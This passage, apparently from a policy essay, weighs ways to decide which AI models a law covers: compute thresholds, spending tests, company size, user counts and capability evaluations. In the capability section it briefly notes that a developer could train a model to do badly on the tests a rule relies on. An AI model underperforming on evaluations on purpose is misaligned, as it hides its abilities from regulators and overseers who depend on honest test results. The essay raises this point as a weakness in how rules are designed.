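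Erben and colleagues want to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than all models above a fixed level of capability. Efficiency gains matter less for this purpose, because developers have tended to use the savings to train larger models, and the largest training runs have stayed at the frontier. But a model's rank does not by itself show how dangerous it is, since the twenty-first model might be more capable than the one that came first a year earlier.

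Such a rule could set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. But a developer could not calculate that number while its competitors kept their totals secret, and a leading company could change the threshold by choosing what to disclose. A fixed number that the regulator revises is easier to obey. Even this use of thresholds would fail if developers stopped training larger models and instead improved old ones with little compute, though Erben and colleagues saw no sign of that in 2025.

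Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also fear that developers might stop training just below a threshold and release models with more errors and biases than necessary, though they give no example of this happening. Still, any sharp limit creates some incentive to stay below it, and the only remedies are to keep the duties above it light or to introduce them in steps.

### Triggers based on spending or capability

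A test based on money also depends on what counts as spending. Suppose a rule applies to companies that spend $1 billion a year on AI research and development, as one of the tests in Anthropic's framework does. A company with few other costs buys 100,000 H100s for $3.5 billion and uses them for a single 29-day training run. Its spending this year is $3.5 billion if the whole purchase counts, $700 million if its accountants spread the cost over five years, and about $140 million if the rule values the run at rental prices. Casper and colleagues' definition of development excludes hardware purchases and human labour, which would leave out much of what a company normally calls its research budget.

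They do want a cost threshold, but as a second trigger independent of the first. Training data written by people costs a lot but takes almost no computation, while data written by a model is cheap but takes many operations. A developer could therefore get below one limit by changing its mix of data, so exceeding either limit should trigger the rule. SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act instead required a model to exceed both limits, so a developer could escape by staying below either one.

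Bommasani and colleagues warn that a general measure of a developer's size, such as its number of employees, can miss important AI companies, some of which are fairly small, and include large firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The number of users is a better indicator of a model's effects, but a developer may not know that number if anyone can download the model.

Measured capability comes closest to what most of these rules are meant to address. Bommasani and colleagues compare such a test to the US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products. Laboratories have standard ways to measure lead, but Pistillo and colleagues find no standard way to measure what a model can do. A model's score may change if the evaluator rewords a question slightly, or if the questions were in its training data. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can hardly prove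 that a model lacks one, and a developer could train its model to do badly on the tests a rule relies on. The results also come too late for any duty that should apply before training.

A capability test also has to specify an amount of computation. Models often do better if they can reason for longer, or if they make many attempts and submit the best one. A rule that covers every model able to solve a given set of hacking problems therefore needs to state how much inference compute the evaluator may use on each problem. Otherwise the rule could cover a model when a government agency tests it for a week but not when its developer tests it for an hour.
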